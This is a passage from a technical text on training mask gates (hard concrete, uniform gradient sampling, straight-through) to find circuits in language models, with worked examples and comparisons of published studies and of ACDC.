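With $s = 1$ and $T = 2/3$, a draw of $u = 0.2$ gives $v = 0.36$ and a gate of 0.33. A draw of $u = 0.05$ gives a stretched value of −0.04, which clips to 0, and $u = 0.9$ gives 1.09, which clips to 1. Without the stretch, the gate could get close to 0 and 1 but never reach them.

The probability that a gate is non-zero follows from these steps. The gate is above 0 when $v > 0.1/1.2$, which means

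$$s + \ln\frac{u}{1-u} > T \ln\frac{0.1}{1.1}.$$

The noise term $\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$ has a logistic distribution, so it exceeds any number $x$ with probability $\sigma(-x)$. Therefore

$$P(m > 0) = \sigma\Big(s - T \ln\frac{0.1}{1.1}\Big) \approx \sigma(s + 2.4\,T).$$

The same argument gives $P(m = 1) \approx \sigma(s - 2.4\,T)$. Adding up the first probability over all gates gives the expected number of non-zero gates, the expected $L_0$ norm:

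$$R_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_i \sigma\Big(s_i - T \ln\frac{0.1}{1.1}\Big).$$

This is the count penalty in a form that gradient descent can use.

At $T = 2/3$ and $s = 0$, about 17% of draws are exactly 0, 17% are exactly 1 and 66% fall in between. So despite its name, this gate is mostly soft when the logit is 0. The table shows how the shares change with the logit, and its last column gives the fixed value that Louizos and colleagues use after training.

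| Gate logit $s$ | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 | Fixed value after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0 |
| −1 | 35% | 58% | 7% | 0.22 |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7% | 58% | 35% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% | 1 |

These numbers assume that both the logit and the noise are divided by $T$, as in Louizos and colleagues' formula. Some formulas divide only the noise and then add the logit $s$, which gives the same probabilities as using a logit of $Ts$ in the original formula. The two versions agree at $s = 0$, but at $s = 2$ and $T = 2/3$, dividing only the noise lowers the share of exact ones from 60% to 43% and raises the share of exact zeros from 3% to 5%. A researcher who copies a starting logit or a penalty formula from another paper needs to check which version it uses.

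The expected count also differs from the expected gate value. At $s = 0$ a gate is non-zero with probability 0.83, but its average value is 0.5. *ConSA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as equal. It uses hard concrete gates, trained together with the weights, to choose between attention to the whole text and attention to a short window for each group of heads. The error matters little at the end of training, when nearly every gate is close to 0 or 1, but before that it makes the mask look denser than it is.

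The task gradient reaches the logit only when the drawn gate value is strictly between 0 and 1. The gate's slope with respect to its logit is then $1.2\,v(1-v)/T$, whereas it is zero in a clipped draw. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient becomes sparse but don't expect this to cause trouble. A gate gets a task gradient in about two thirds of its draws at $s = 0$, but in only about 3% at $s = 5$, the value from which Chen and colleagues start.

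### Fixing the mask after training

A circuit needs one definite mask, so the noise has to go. Louizos and colleagues set it to zero, drop the temperature and use

$$\hat m = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,\sigma(s) - 0.1)\big).$$

This is exactly 0 when $s$ is below about −2.4 and exactly 1 when $s$ is above 2.4. Any logit in between gives a partly open gate, which is acceptable for compressing a network but not for identifying a circuit. Chen and colleagues instead keep every component with a positive logit.

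Either way, the network now runs on a mask that may differ from every mask used in training. For example, a gate with a logit of −1 has a 0.65 chance of being non-zero, so the penalty counts it as 0.65 of a component, and the rest of the network has adapted to receiving some of that component's output most of the time. Keeping only gates with positive logits removes the component entirely. If many logits end near zero, these mismatches add up, and they probably contributed to the near-chance accuracy that Savarese and colleagues saw when they fixed such masks at high sparsity.

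### First uses on language models

Voita and colleagues put hard concrete gates on the attention heads of a translation model in 2019, but the gates played only a limited part in showing that heads specialise. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues point out in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) that Voita and colleagues used the penalty only to prune the less important heads, and worked out the roles of heads by studying their attention patterns.

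De Cao and colleagues wanted to use the mask itself to locate a function. They studied an LSTM with 1,300 hidden units across two layers. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word and updates a vector of hidden units at each step. One task was subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "admire" to "admires" after "The doctors definitely". They looked for a few units that would flip the choice when overwritten at the subject. They did the same for a second task, in which the model chooses "he" or "she" after a profession.

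In their notation, a mask value of 1 means "replace". The replacement is a constant learned along with the mask. The loss is the probability of the form the model preferred divided by the probability of the other form. A constraint limits the number of replaced units, and a KL term discourages changes to the model's other predictions.

| Task | When the units are overwritten | Choices flipped | Units |
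|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | At the subject only | 88.8% | 5.0 |
| Agreement | At every word | 99.3% | 3.3 |
| Pronoun | At the subject only | 95.8% | 5.7 |
| Pronoun | At every word | 100% | 3.3 |

Lakretz and colleagues (2019) had already identified two of the units found for agreement by setting single units to zero, which gives the method some independent support. On five newly trained copies of the LSTM, the method found 4.7 units on average and flipped 88.7% of the choices.

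The trained constant makes the result weaker evidence about how the model normally works. Li and Janson choose their constant to do as little damage as possible, whereas De Cao and colleagues choose theirs to change the answer. A unit could therefore be selected because setting it to an extreme value pushes the output in the right direction, even if the model rarely uses the unit that way. The KL term guards against constants that disrupt everything, but on agreement it made almost no difference to the accuracy or the number of units. De Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the units are specialised.

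They also compared hard concrete gates with the score-function estimator on agreement. The limit in the table is the value of the sparsity constraint, and a lower limit allows fewer units.

| Estimator | Limit | Choices flipped | Units | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | 0.02 | 92.3% | 4.3 | 0.5 hours |
| Score function | 0.02 | 87.6% | 6.0 | 3.6 hours |
| Score function | 0.05 | 100% | 20.0 | 5.2 hours |

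At the same limit, hard concrete was better on every measure and about seven times faster. The score function reached perfect accuracy at the looser limit, but with nearly five times as many units.

### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson tried hard concrete gates on edges, which Edge Pruning also uses, and found that many logits were still near zero after 10,000 batches. They designed another random gate, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), that is partly open less often.

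Each edge has a probability $p = \sigma(s)$ of belonging to the circuit. Let $w = p(1-p)$. For every example, the gate takes one of three kinds of value:

- a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, with probability $w$;
- exactly 1, with probability $p - w/2$;
- exactly 0, with probability $1 - p - w/2$.

At $p = 0.5$ the gate is partly open in 25% of draws, compared with 66% for hard concrete at $T = 2/3$. At $p = 0.9$ the shares are 9% and 33%.

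The uniform draws are there to measure the full effect of removing an edge. With coin-flip gates, the slope of the expected loss with respect to $p_k$ is the average difference between the loss with edge $k$ and the loss without it. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that difference is the average slope along the way:

$$L(m_k = 1) - L(m_k = 0) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_k}\, dm_k.$$

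A gradient taken at a uniformly random value of $m_k$ gives an estimate of the removal effect that is correct on average, as long as every other gate is 0 or 1. For example, the one-gate loss $a(1-m)^2$ has slope $-2a$ when the gate is closed ($m=0$) and 0 when it is open ($m=1$). The average slope between them is $-a$, which equals the change in loss from opening the gate. Attribution patching would miss this component because it uses only the slope at $m=1$.

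Estimating each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small separately would take far too many passes. UGS therefore lets many edges be partly open in the same sample and assumes that they affect one another's gradients only a little. That assumption is doubtful early on, when the logits are at their starting value of 1 and about 6,400 edges are partly open in any sample. The assumption becomes safer as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

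For each edge, the algorithm averages the gradient over only the samples in which that edge's gate was partly open. Li and Janson typically use batches of 60 samples, with five inputs each repeated twelve times with different gates. In about 55% of such batches, the gate of an edge with $p = 0.99$ is never partly open, so only the sparsity penalty acts on that edge.

In both of Li and Janson's random methods, exact zeros let the algorithm find edges that no longer lie on any path from input to output after each draw, and close them as well. Both methods also update the trained replacement constants only through gates that are exactly 0, because a partly open gate would pull the constant towards the best value for a blend, which may be a poor value for a full replacement.

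UGS found circuits with lower loss than hard concrete did at any given size, on both the gift-recipient and year-completion tasks and under all four kinds of replacement value that Li and Janson tried. Their headline figures, though, compare UGS with ACDC, a method by Conmy and colleagues that tests edges one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely raises the loss. On the gift-recipient task, a UGS circuit with a KL divergence of 0.220 from the full model had 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit of similar quality.

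The final logits also differ: under UGS, all but a few ended strongly positive or strongly negative, so the choice of cut-off hardly mattered. Under hard concrete, many edges had logits near the cut-off, although Li and Janson observed that including those edges didn't generally change performance. Having many logits near the cut-off therefore need not cause a large rounding gap, but it does make it partly arbitrary which edges are in the circuit.

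### The straight-through estimator

The second family uses no randomness. The gate is 1 if the logit is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network runs on exactly that mask. A step function has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so the backward pass pretends that the gate was a sigmoid:

$$\hat m = [\,s > 0\,], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\bigg|_{m = \hat m} \cdot \frac{1}{T}\,\sigma(s/T)\big(1 - \sigma(s/T)\big).$$

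The first factor is the ordinary gate gradient, calculated on the binary mask, and the second is the borrowed slope. Closed gates also get a gradient, because $\partial L/\partial m$ at 0 measures how the loss would change if the gate opened slightly. With hard concrete, a gate clipped to 0 gets no gradient until a later draw falls between 0 and 1.

The combined gradient is biased, meaning it isn't the slope of any loss the network has. In the one-gate example, opening the gate changes the loss by $-a$. The straight-through gradient instead uses a slope of 0 when the gate is open and $-2a$ when it is closed. If the loss were linear in $m$, both slopes would equal $-a$ and this source of error would vanish.

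The error can keep a gate from settling during training. Suppose $a = 1$ and a sparsity penalty adds $\lambda = 0.4$ to the loss when the gate is open, with its gradient passing through the same borrowed slope. While the gate is open, only the penalty acts, and the logit falls until the gate closes. The task gradient then pushes it open again. With small steps of plain gradient descent, the gate keeps switching and is open 80% of the time. With $\lambda = 1.4$, when the component isn't worth keeping, the gate is still open 30% of the time. L1 leaves a soft gate at the same values, 0.8 and 0.3. But a researcher who takes the mask from the last step will find the gate in the wrong state 20% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. Checking how often each gate was open over the last few hundred steps would expose the problem with almost no extra computation.

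### OpenAI's pruning of weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used straight-through gates to find very small circuits (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which should make its function easier to understand. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

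The components are single neurons, single channels within attention heads, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Removing a component sets its value to its mean over the training data.

1. Give each component a parameter and clamp it to between −1 and 1 after every update.
2. Apply a step function, so that the mask in the forward pass is binary.
3. Use the slope of a sigmoid in the backward pass.
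4. Minimise the task's cross-entropy plus a coefficient times $k$, the number of components kept.
5. After training, search by bisection for the $k$ at which the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15.

Step 4 penalizes the true count, which has no slope of its own but gets one from the sigmoid in step 3. The clamping in step 1 keeps that slope large enough for closed gates to reopen. At a temperature of 1, where Gao and colleagues start their tuning, a parameter at −1 still has a backward slope 79% as large as one at 0. Without a clamp, the parameter of a component that looked useless early on could fall so low that the slope would almost vanish.

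Because of step 5, the final mask isn't always the one that training produced. Gao and colleagues report that their final $k$ sometimes differs substantially from the $k$ at the end of training. They also rescaled and shifted the output logits before measuring the loss, because the pruned models were often badly calibrated, but they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

At every target loss Gao and colleagues tried, the learned masks gave much smaller circuits than keeping the components with the highest gradient attribution scores. But they tuned the settings separately for every combination of model and task, with 256 pruning runs each, and the first runs usually gave poor results. The algorithm also kept some components that had almost no effect on the loss, and the researchers removed these by hand before interpreting a circuit.

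After that cleaning, the circuit for closing strings had 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another encodes which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. Across the tasks, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit's components badly damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

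### Choosing exactly k heads

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* combines a straight-through gate with a fixed circuit size. Its mask selects the heads that control whether a model reports a signal at one of ten labelled tokens or answers "none".

To make the model report a position when there is no signal, the researchers start from a clean run and replace some heads' outputs at the last token with those from a run with a signal. They train the mask to raise the model's preference for a position over "none", and train a separate mask for the reverse direction.

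In the forward pass, the mask replaces exactly $k$ heads, so a head can enter the set only if its logit rises above that of a head already in it. This removes the need for a sparsity penalty, since changing every logit by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged. The researchers chose $k = 32$ on validation data.

Each mask selected 32 heads from a few middle layers. That is a small share of the model's heads, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B it is a quarter of the 128 heads in the four layers searched. The comparison with random sets of 32 heads from the same layers is therefore essential. On validation data, the learned sets changed the reports more than the random sets did. Masks trained only with the labels 0 to 9 in order also worked with letters, words and shuffled labels.

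### Bias, variance and the rounding gap

Bias here means a systematic difference between the estimated gradient and the true gradient of the expected loss under binary gates, and variance means the noise that random gates add to the estimate.

| Method | Bias | Variance from the gates | Rounding gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | None | Very high | Small once the probabilities are near 0 or 1 |
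| Hard concrete | From partly open gates | Moderate | Can be large if many logits stay near 0 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | From several gates being partly open together | Moderate | Usually small, because most logits end far from 0 |
| Straight-through | From using the slope at one end | None | None for the last mask used in training |

Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, argue against straight-through masks. They look for small subnetworks of image classifiers that train well from an early stage, and they learn the mask with frozen weights, as a circuit search does. They object that straight-through gradients are biased and leave many weights stagnant, so the search may never consider those weights. They prefer the concrete gate, which is the hard concrete gate without stretching and clipping, and describe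 its gradients as unbiased.

That description holds only for the softened problem. In the one-gate example at $p = 0.5$, the expected task loss is $0.50a$ with a coin-flip gate but about $0.40a$ with a hard concrete gate with $s = 0$ and $T = 2/3$, because the loss with a half-closed gate is lower than the average of the losses with the gate open and closed. The gradient is correct for a loss that understates how much removal increases the task loss. Lowering the temperature reduces this error but makes the gradient noisier.

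Arora and Teuscher's results don't isolate the effect of the estimator either. With 1.44% of the weights kept, their method reached 80.3% accuracy on a ten-class image task, while edge-popup, a straight-through method, scored 10.0%, no better than guessing. But Gem-Miner, which they criticize for the same reason, scored 77.9%. Since both methods share the alleged flaw, this suggests that something else caused edge-popup's failure, perhaps the fixed sparsity it imposes on each layer, which Gem-Miner avoids.

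Gao and colleagues, by contrast, tried hard concrete gates for pruning and couldn't beat their straight-through algorithm, though they give no figures for the comparison. When they used hard concrete gates to train sparse weights from scratch, the loss was slightly higher at every sparsity than with their usual method of keeping the largest weights. They note that this agrees with the machine translation results in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). However, sparse training differs from finding a circuit in a frozen model because the weights can adapt to the mask.

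## Starting values, schedules and convergence

Two training runs with the same objective, data and type of gate can produce different masks, because a binarisation penalty often creates more than one local minimum in the objective. Which minimum a gate reaches depends on its starting value and on when each penalty is introduced.

### One gate with two resting places

Take the one-gate objective with both penalties,

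$$a(1-m)^2 + \lambda m + \mu m(1-m),$$

and set $a = 1$, $\lambda = 1.4$ and $\mu = 2$. The objective reduces to $1 + 1.4m - m^2$. It equals 1 at $m = 0$, climbs to 1.49 at $m = 0.7$ and falls back to 1.4 at $m = 1$. The gate should therefore close, but it gets stuck open if it starts above 0.7, as it does in a mask that starts fully open.

If $\mu$ starts at zero and rises slowly to the same final value, the starting point stops mattering. With no binarisation penalty, the gate settles at 0.3 from any start. As $\mu$ rises, the resting point moves to

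$$m = \frac{0.6 - \mu}{2(1-\mu)},$$

which reaches 0 at $\mu = 0.6$. The trap at 1 appears only when $\mu$ passes 1.4, and by then the gate is already shut. Under the same ramp, the gate of a component worth keeping rises to 1.

The quadratic task loss has zero gradient at $m = 1$, so only the two penalties act on a fully open gate. The $\lambda$ penalty pushes the gate down and the $\mu$ penalty pushes it up, so the gate is trapped at $m = 1$ when $\mu$ exceeds $\lambda$.

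How slowly $\mu$ has to rise depends on how fast the gate falls. Suppose the gate with $\lambda = 1.4$ starts at 1 and moves by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. If $\mu$ jumps from 0 to 2, the gate closes only if the jump comes after at least 28 steps, when the gate has fallen below 0.7. If $\mu$ instead rises linearly from the first step, the rise has to take at least about 60 steps. In a real network the gates fall at different speeds, and a ramp that suits the fast ones can leave the slow ones stuck open.

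This suggests letting the task loss and the sparsity penalty sort the gates before binarising them. This order doesn't correct gates that are sorted wrongly, though. If the task loss is $(1-m)^4$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the component is worth keeping, but its gate settles at 0.47 before binarisation and a slow ramp then takes it to 0.

There is little direct evidence for the rule, as a search found no experiments that change only the starting value or schedule of a mask on a frozen language model. The ablations in *IBCircuit* (2026), whose sigmoid masks control Gaussian noise added to components, change the type of gate and the sparsity objective instead. Advice on starting values and schedules therefore rests on toy examples like this one and on settings that worked for the researchers who chose them.

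### Where to start the gates

The obvious choice is to start with every gate open. The masked network then behaves like the full one, so the first gradients are computed on the model in its normal state.

Starting with every gate closed works poorly for circuits, because their components often work in sequence. With contrasting prompts, if every earlier component sends its corrupted output, a head that relies on those components produces nearly its own corrupted output. Because this is so close to the head's replacement value, its gate gets almost no task gradient until the earlier components' gates open. Opening those gates may in turn not help with the task until the head's gate opens.

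The starting value can determine whether gates stay open, as a chain of two components shows. With task loss $(1 - m_A m_B)^2$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the total loss is 0.4 with both gates fully open and 1 with both closed. If the gates start at the same value, they settle at 0.95 if that value is above about 0.10 and close if it is below. Longer chains are more sensitive to the starting value. With six components and $\lambda = 0.1$, the total loss is 0.6 with all gates fully open, still less than the loss of 1 with all closed. But if the gates start at 0.5, only 1/64 of the signal gets through the chain. The task gradient on each gate then has magnitude 0.06, less than the penalty's 0.1, so all six close. If the gates start fully open, they settle at 0.99.

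Starting with the gates closed works better for redundant components. For the two heads that copy the same name, the task loss has zero slope with respect to each gate when both are open, but a slope of −1 when both are closed, so gradient descent on the task loss starts opening them immediately.

Starting each gate at 0.5 puts it where the sigmoid is steepest and equally close to 0 and 1. However, the network then begins with every output half replaced, a state that no real input produces. Mondorf and colleagues started close to this point, at a logit of 0.05, and still found faithful circuits, so the problem isn't always serious.

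The halfway point between keeping and removing a component also depends on the rounding rule. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* keeps a component if its hard concrete gate is more likely to be non-zero than zero. This puts the cut-off at a logit of about −1.6, so a gate whose logit starts at 0 already counts as kept by a wide margin.

Random starting values are useful mainly for breaking ties between gates that would otherwise move together. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* starts the logits at zero plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.003, the first update can reorder the heads, so the noise has little lasting influence. Noise spread over the range from 0 to 1 would be much riskier with an early binarisation penalty, because the penalty would make many of the random values permanent.

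Researchers could also start the gates from attribution scores, opening those with high scores and closing the rest. Bhaskar and colleagues propose running a fast approximate method before Edge Pruning, but leave it to future work. The mask could then inherit errors in the scores. Attribution patching gives the two copying heads a score of zero, so both gates would start closed. With only the L1 penalty and $\lambda$ below 1, the task loss reopens them. If a binarisation penalty is already active and $\lambda + \mu$ exceeds 1, both stay closed.

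### Saturated gates and the Adam optimiser

Starting a sigmoid gate open requires a large logit, where the sigmoid is almost flat. At a logit of 5, the gate is 0.993 and its slope is 0.0066, compared with a slope of 0.25 at a logit of 0. The logit's gradient, whether from the task or an L1 penalty, is therefore about 38 times smaller than it would be at a logit of 0.

With plain gradient descent this would be crippling. If a component does nothing for the task, only the penalty moves its gate, and with learning rate $\eta$ the trip from a logit of 5 to a logit of 0 takes about

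$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\int_0^5 \frac{ds}{\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))} = \frac{e^5 - e^{-5} + 10}{\eta\lambda} \approx \frac{158}{\eta\lambda}$$

steps. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* starts its logits at 5 with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, which would mean 158 million steps. The study trains for 1,000.

It can do so because it uses AdamW, a version of Adam, which divides each gradient's running average by its typical size, so a constant factor of 1/38 cancels. By a rough calculation, the same trip takes about 300 steps. (Dividing 5 by the learning rate would give 500, but the gradient grows as the gate leaves the flat region, and Adam's average still includes the smaller gradients from earlier.)

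Some effects of saturation remain under Adam. Near $m = 1$, the task slope in the one-gate example is $2a(1-m)$, or $0.013a$ at a logit of 5, so the penalty outweighs it unless $a$ is more than 75 times $\lambda$. The gates of important and useless components then fall at about the same pace. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, an important component's gate falls from a logit of 5 to 1.4 before the task slope balances the penalty. If gates start high, this shared descent takes up much of a short run, and during it the mask values do little to distinguish important components from useless ones.

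Gradient noise also slows Adam down. If a gate's task gradient changes sign from batch to batch and is typically ten times larger than the penalty's gradient, the task gradients mostly cancel in Adam's running average, leaving the penalty's gradient. Adam divides that average by the gradient's typical size, which is still about ten times larger, so the gate drifts at about a tenth of the learning rate per step.

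Very small gradients also slow learning because Adam adds a constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the number it divides by. The penalty in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* gives each logit a starting gradient of $6.6 \times 10^{-7}$, well above the constant. If the same $\lambda$ multiplied the average gate over 1,200 heads instead of the sum, the gradient would be $5.5 \times 10^{-10}$, and a gate without a task gradient would begin moving at about 5% of the normal speed.

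When the logits fall together, all the gates can close in the same step. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* runs the network on rounded gates and allows no rise in loss. While all the logits are positive, the masked loss equals the original loss, so the task term is exactly zero, at the kink of $\max(0, \cdot)$. If the code returns a zero gradient there, only the penalty acts, and it pushes every logit equally, so all the heads would cross the cut-off together. If the code returns a nonzero gradient, the heads separate from the start. Standard software functions for this maximum return different gradients at the kink, so anyone copying the objective should check how many heads are open at each step. Adding a little random noise to the starting logits would spread out the crossings.

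### How far a gate can travel

The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far Adam can move a logit. Chen and colleagues start their logits at 5 so that every attention head begins with full attention and changes only if the loss allows it. The one learning rate they state climbs to 0.0003 over 300 steps and then decays, for 1,000 steps in total. Summed over all the steps, it comes to about 0.16, so no logit could fall below 4.8. Yet sparsity reached its targets of 25%, 50% and 75%, so the gates presumably had a separate, larger learning rate.

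The same calculation casts doubt on one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. They also trained plain gates, started at 1.0 and clamped between 0 and 1, with an L1 penalty and no sparsity target. These gates ended at almost the same value in all 28 layers, which they take as a sign that one number per layer receives too little signal. But at the stated learning rate, no gate could have dropped below about 0.84 during training. The comparison also changes the gate, the penalty and the starting value together, so we can't tell which caused the uniform result.

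Settings differ widely between studies.

| Study | Gate parameter at the start | Learning rate | What changes during training | Mask reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 5.0 | 0.0003 at its peak (the only one stated) | Multipliers adjust until sparsity meets a fixed target | Logits above 0 |
| *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* | 5.0 | 0.01 | No penalty or temperature schedule | The step with the lowest loss ratio out of 1,000 |
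| *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* | 0 ± 0.001 | 0.003 | $T$ falls from 1.0 to 0.1 over two passes through the data | The 32 highest logits |
| Gao and colleagues | 0.1 ± 0.01 | 0.003 | Learning rate falls linearly | Size adjusted afterwards to reach a target loss |

The last row shows the values from which Gao and colleagues start their automatic tuning. The gates start barely open, and at that learning rate one can close after about 33 steps. This avoids the long descent from 5, but it leaves few steps for a consistent gradient direction to emerge before components start to disappear. The tuner also varies the starting level and the noise, but it changes many settings together, so the better results from later tuning runs don't establish the effect of the starting level.

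In the introspection study, unlike in ordinary annealing, lowering the temperature $T$ affects only the backward pass, because dividing every logit by $T$ doesn't change which $k$ are highest. As $T$ falls, the sigmoid's slope becomes concentrated on logits near 0, but the boundary between selected and unselected heads may be elsewhere. If the boundary is at a logit of 0.5 when $T = 0.1$, a head there has a slope of 0.066, while a head at 0 has one of 2.5. Adam offsets part of this imbalance. Centring the sigmoid on the $k$-th highest logit would remove it more directly.

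*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* keeps the mask from the step with the best loss instead of the last step. This protects against a late collapse, but because the choice doesn't depend on how many heads remain, the selected mask can come from the middle of training, while gates are still closing.

Unfinished training also makes penalty weights hard to compare. *IBCircuit* finds that a larger weight gives a sparser circuit with a higher KL divergence after the same number of steps. Some of that difference may come from how fast the circuit becomes sparse, because a run with a smaller weight might become just as sparse if it continued. The comparison isolates the weight's effect on the final circuit only if the gates have stopped changing in both runs.

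### Raising the target gradually

Bhaskar and colleagues apply the "sort first" idea to sparsity. Their target sparsity $t$ starts at 0, which the full model already meets, and rises linearly for most of training.

| Run | Steps | Steps over which the target rises | Final edge target | Learning rate for the gates | Learning-rate warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3,000 | 2,500 | Up to 1.1 | 0.8 (1 for the simplest task) | – |
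| CodeLlama-13B | 6,000 | 5,500 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 200 steps |
| Compiled model, proportion of x's | 720 | 640 | 0.92 | 1 | 96 steps |
| Compiled model, list reversal | 6,000 | 5,900 | 1.02 | 0.03 | 1,500 steps |

The GPT-2 schedule has a final target of 1.1, which raises the number of edges to be removed by about 14 at each step. The target passes 1 at about step 2,273, and after that the multiplier $\lambda_1$ can only rise. At a learning rate of 0.8, $\lambda_1$ increases by almost 600 by the end of training, which adds roughly 0.02 to the push on each edge gate. The last quarter of training therefore works like an ordinary run with a steadily growing $\lambda$.

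The learning rates are far larger than in the other studies. At 0.8 per step, a logit can cross its useful range in a few steps, so each gate can adjust quickly as the target moves. The gates are random, and Bhaskar and colleagues turned off dropout because the separate randomness it added to the network made training noisy.

They always report the final mask. To round it, they average all the gate values and search for the threshold that keeps that fraction of the gates. Rounding this way leaves the average gate value unchanged, although it can still change the task loss. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

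Chen and colleagues, by contrast, apply the final target from the first step. Sparsity overshot to a similar high level whatever the target was, then came back down. Runs with the 25% target took longest to settle because their sparsity had the furthest to fall. Saturation probably contributes to the overshoot. While the logits are near 5, sparsity hardly changes, so the multipliers keep growing. When the gates reach the steep part of the sigmoid, they move together, and the multipliers take time to shrink. Heads that belong in the final mask may close during the overshoot and have to reopen. A rising target should reduce the overshoot, because the gap between target and actual sparsity, which drives the multipliers, stays small.

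Requiring each layer to meet the target separately also helped, keeping the constraint loss close to zero almost throughout. A single target for all heads gave the largest swings and the slowest convergence.

### Edge Pruning's second set of gates

Edge Pruning also needed its second gate on each component. With gates on edges alone, runs tended to get stuck at low sparsity, although Bhaskar and colleagues give no figures. If component $j$ has the gate $m_j$, the effective gate on an edge is the product

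$$\tilde m_{ji} = m_{ji}\, m_j .$$

The number of edges suggests why this helps. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges. To disconnect it, edge gates alone would have to close 409 times, each on the basis of a small and noisy gradient. The component gate's task gradient adds up the evidence from all of them:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_j} = \sum_i m_{ji}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde m_{ji}} .$$

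If the 409 effects point the same way and their noise is independent, the signal grows 409-fold and the noise only about 20-fold.

Multiplying gates together can leave them stuck at 0. When $m_j$ is 0, the edge gates behind it get no task gradient, and when all the edge gates are 0, $m_j$ gets none. If both happen, the task gradient can't reopen either level. Random gates reduce this risk because a later draw may be above 0, but that becomes less likely as the logits fall.

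It is not entirely clear from the published description what pushes the component gates closed. The main text applies the sparsity penalty only to edge gates, but the appendix also lists component targets of 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-2 Small. For CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues explicitly add a separate penalty on component gates, because trial runs on a smaller model reached higher sparsity with it.

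*Multi-Granular Node Pruning* argues that these gates mainly stabilise training and don't make the set of components compact. On the gift-recipient task, it reports that Edge Pruning removed 43% of the attention heads and no MLP layers, while its own method removed 76% of the heads and half of the MLP layers. But the circuit from its method was less faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.47 compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning, so part of the extra pruning may come from accepting a worse match.

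### Signs of trouble during training

Training can fail by leaving the mask almost fully open, which happens if the sparsity penalty is too weak, the logits start too high for the number of steps, or binarisation starts too early. It can also fail by closing the mask completely, which happens if the penalty grows before the task loss can hold the useful gates open. Lowering the penalty weight $\lambda$ after a complete closure may not help, because most components then produce nearly their replacement values and get little gradient from the task loss. It is safer to return to an earlier checkpoint and raise the penalty more slowly.

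Most of these problems show up in the share of gates between 0.1 and 0.9 and the task loss of the rounded mask. Both take little compute to record every hundred steps or so, using the same held-out examples each time. The number of components kept helps to interpret them.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Few intermediate gates early on, but a high rounded loss | Binarisation came before sorting | Raise $\mu$ or lower $T$ later and more slowly |
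| Many intermediate gates at the end | Binarisation was too weak or too late | Train longer, or finish with a higher $\mu$ or lower $T$ |
| Low soft loss, much higher rounded loss | The network depends on half-open gates | Binarise while the other gates can still adjust |
| Nearly identical values for all gates | Only the penalty is moving them, or they have barely moved | Check the task gradient, and multiply the learning rate by the number of steps |
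| The number kept falls to zero within a few steps | The sparsity penalty is too strong or rises too fast | Go back to a checkpoint and use a slower ramp |

The rounded loss has to use the same cut-off as the final mask. For hard concrete gates, the share of intermediate values should be measured without the noise. For straight-through gates, this share means little because the forward mask is always binary, so the number of gates that change value from one check to the next is more useful.

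Logs can't show whether another start would have led to a better mask. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds and got circuits of very similar size and faithfulness, which is reassuring about random variation but doesn't test a different starting level. A direct check is to train once from mostly open gates and once from halfway, then compare the rounded masks on

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda k,$$

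where $k$ is the number of components kept. The binarisation penalty is zero for any binary mask, so the comparison stays fair even if the two runs used different schedules. In the one-gate example, the run that ends open scores 1.4 and the run that ends closed scores 1, which exposes the open gate as a trap.

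## How learned masks compare with other ways of finding circuits

Learned masks have two main rivals. One is ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with the full model and works back from the output, testing one edge at a time. ACDC replaces the edge's activation with the one from the corrupted prompt, and deletes edge $e$ for good if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

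where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of it so far and $\tau$ is a threshold. Each test takes a forward pass, and GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges to test. Because every test takes earlier deletions into account, ACDC copes with the two heads that copy the same name. It deletes the first one it tests and keeps the other. But $\tau$ limits only the rise at each step, and a thousand deletions that each add 0.001 raise the divergence by 1.

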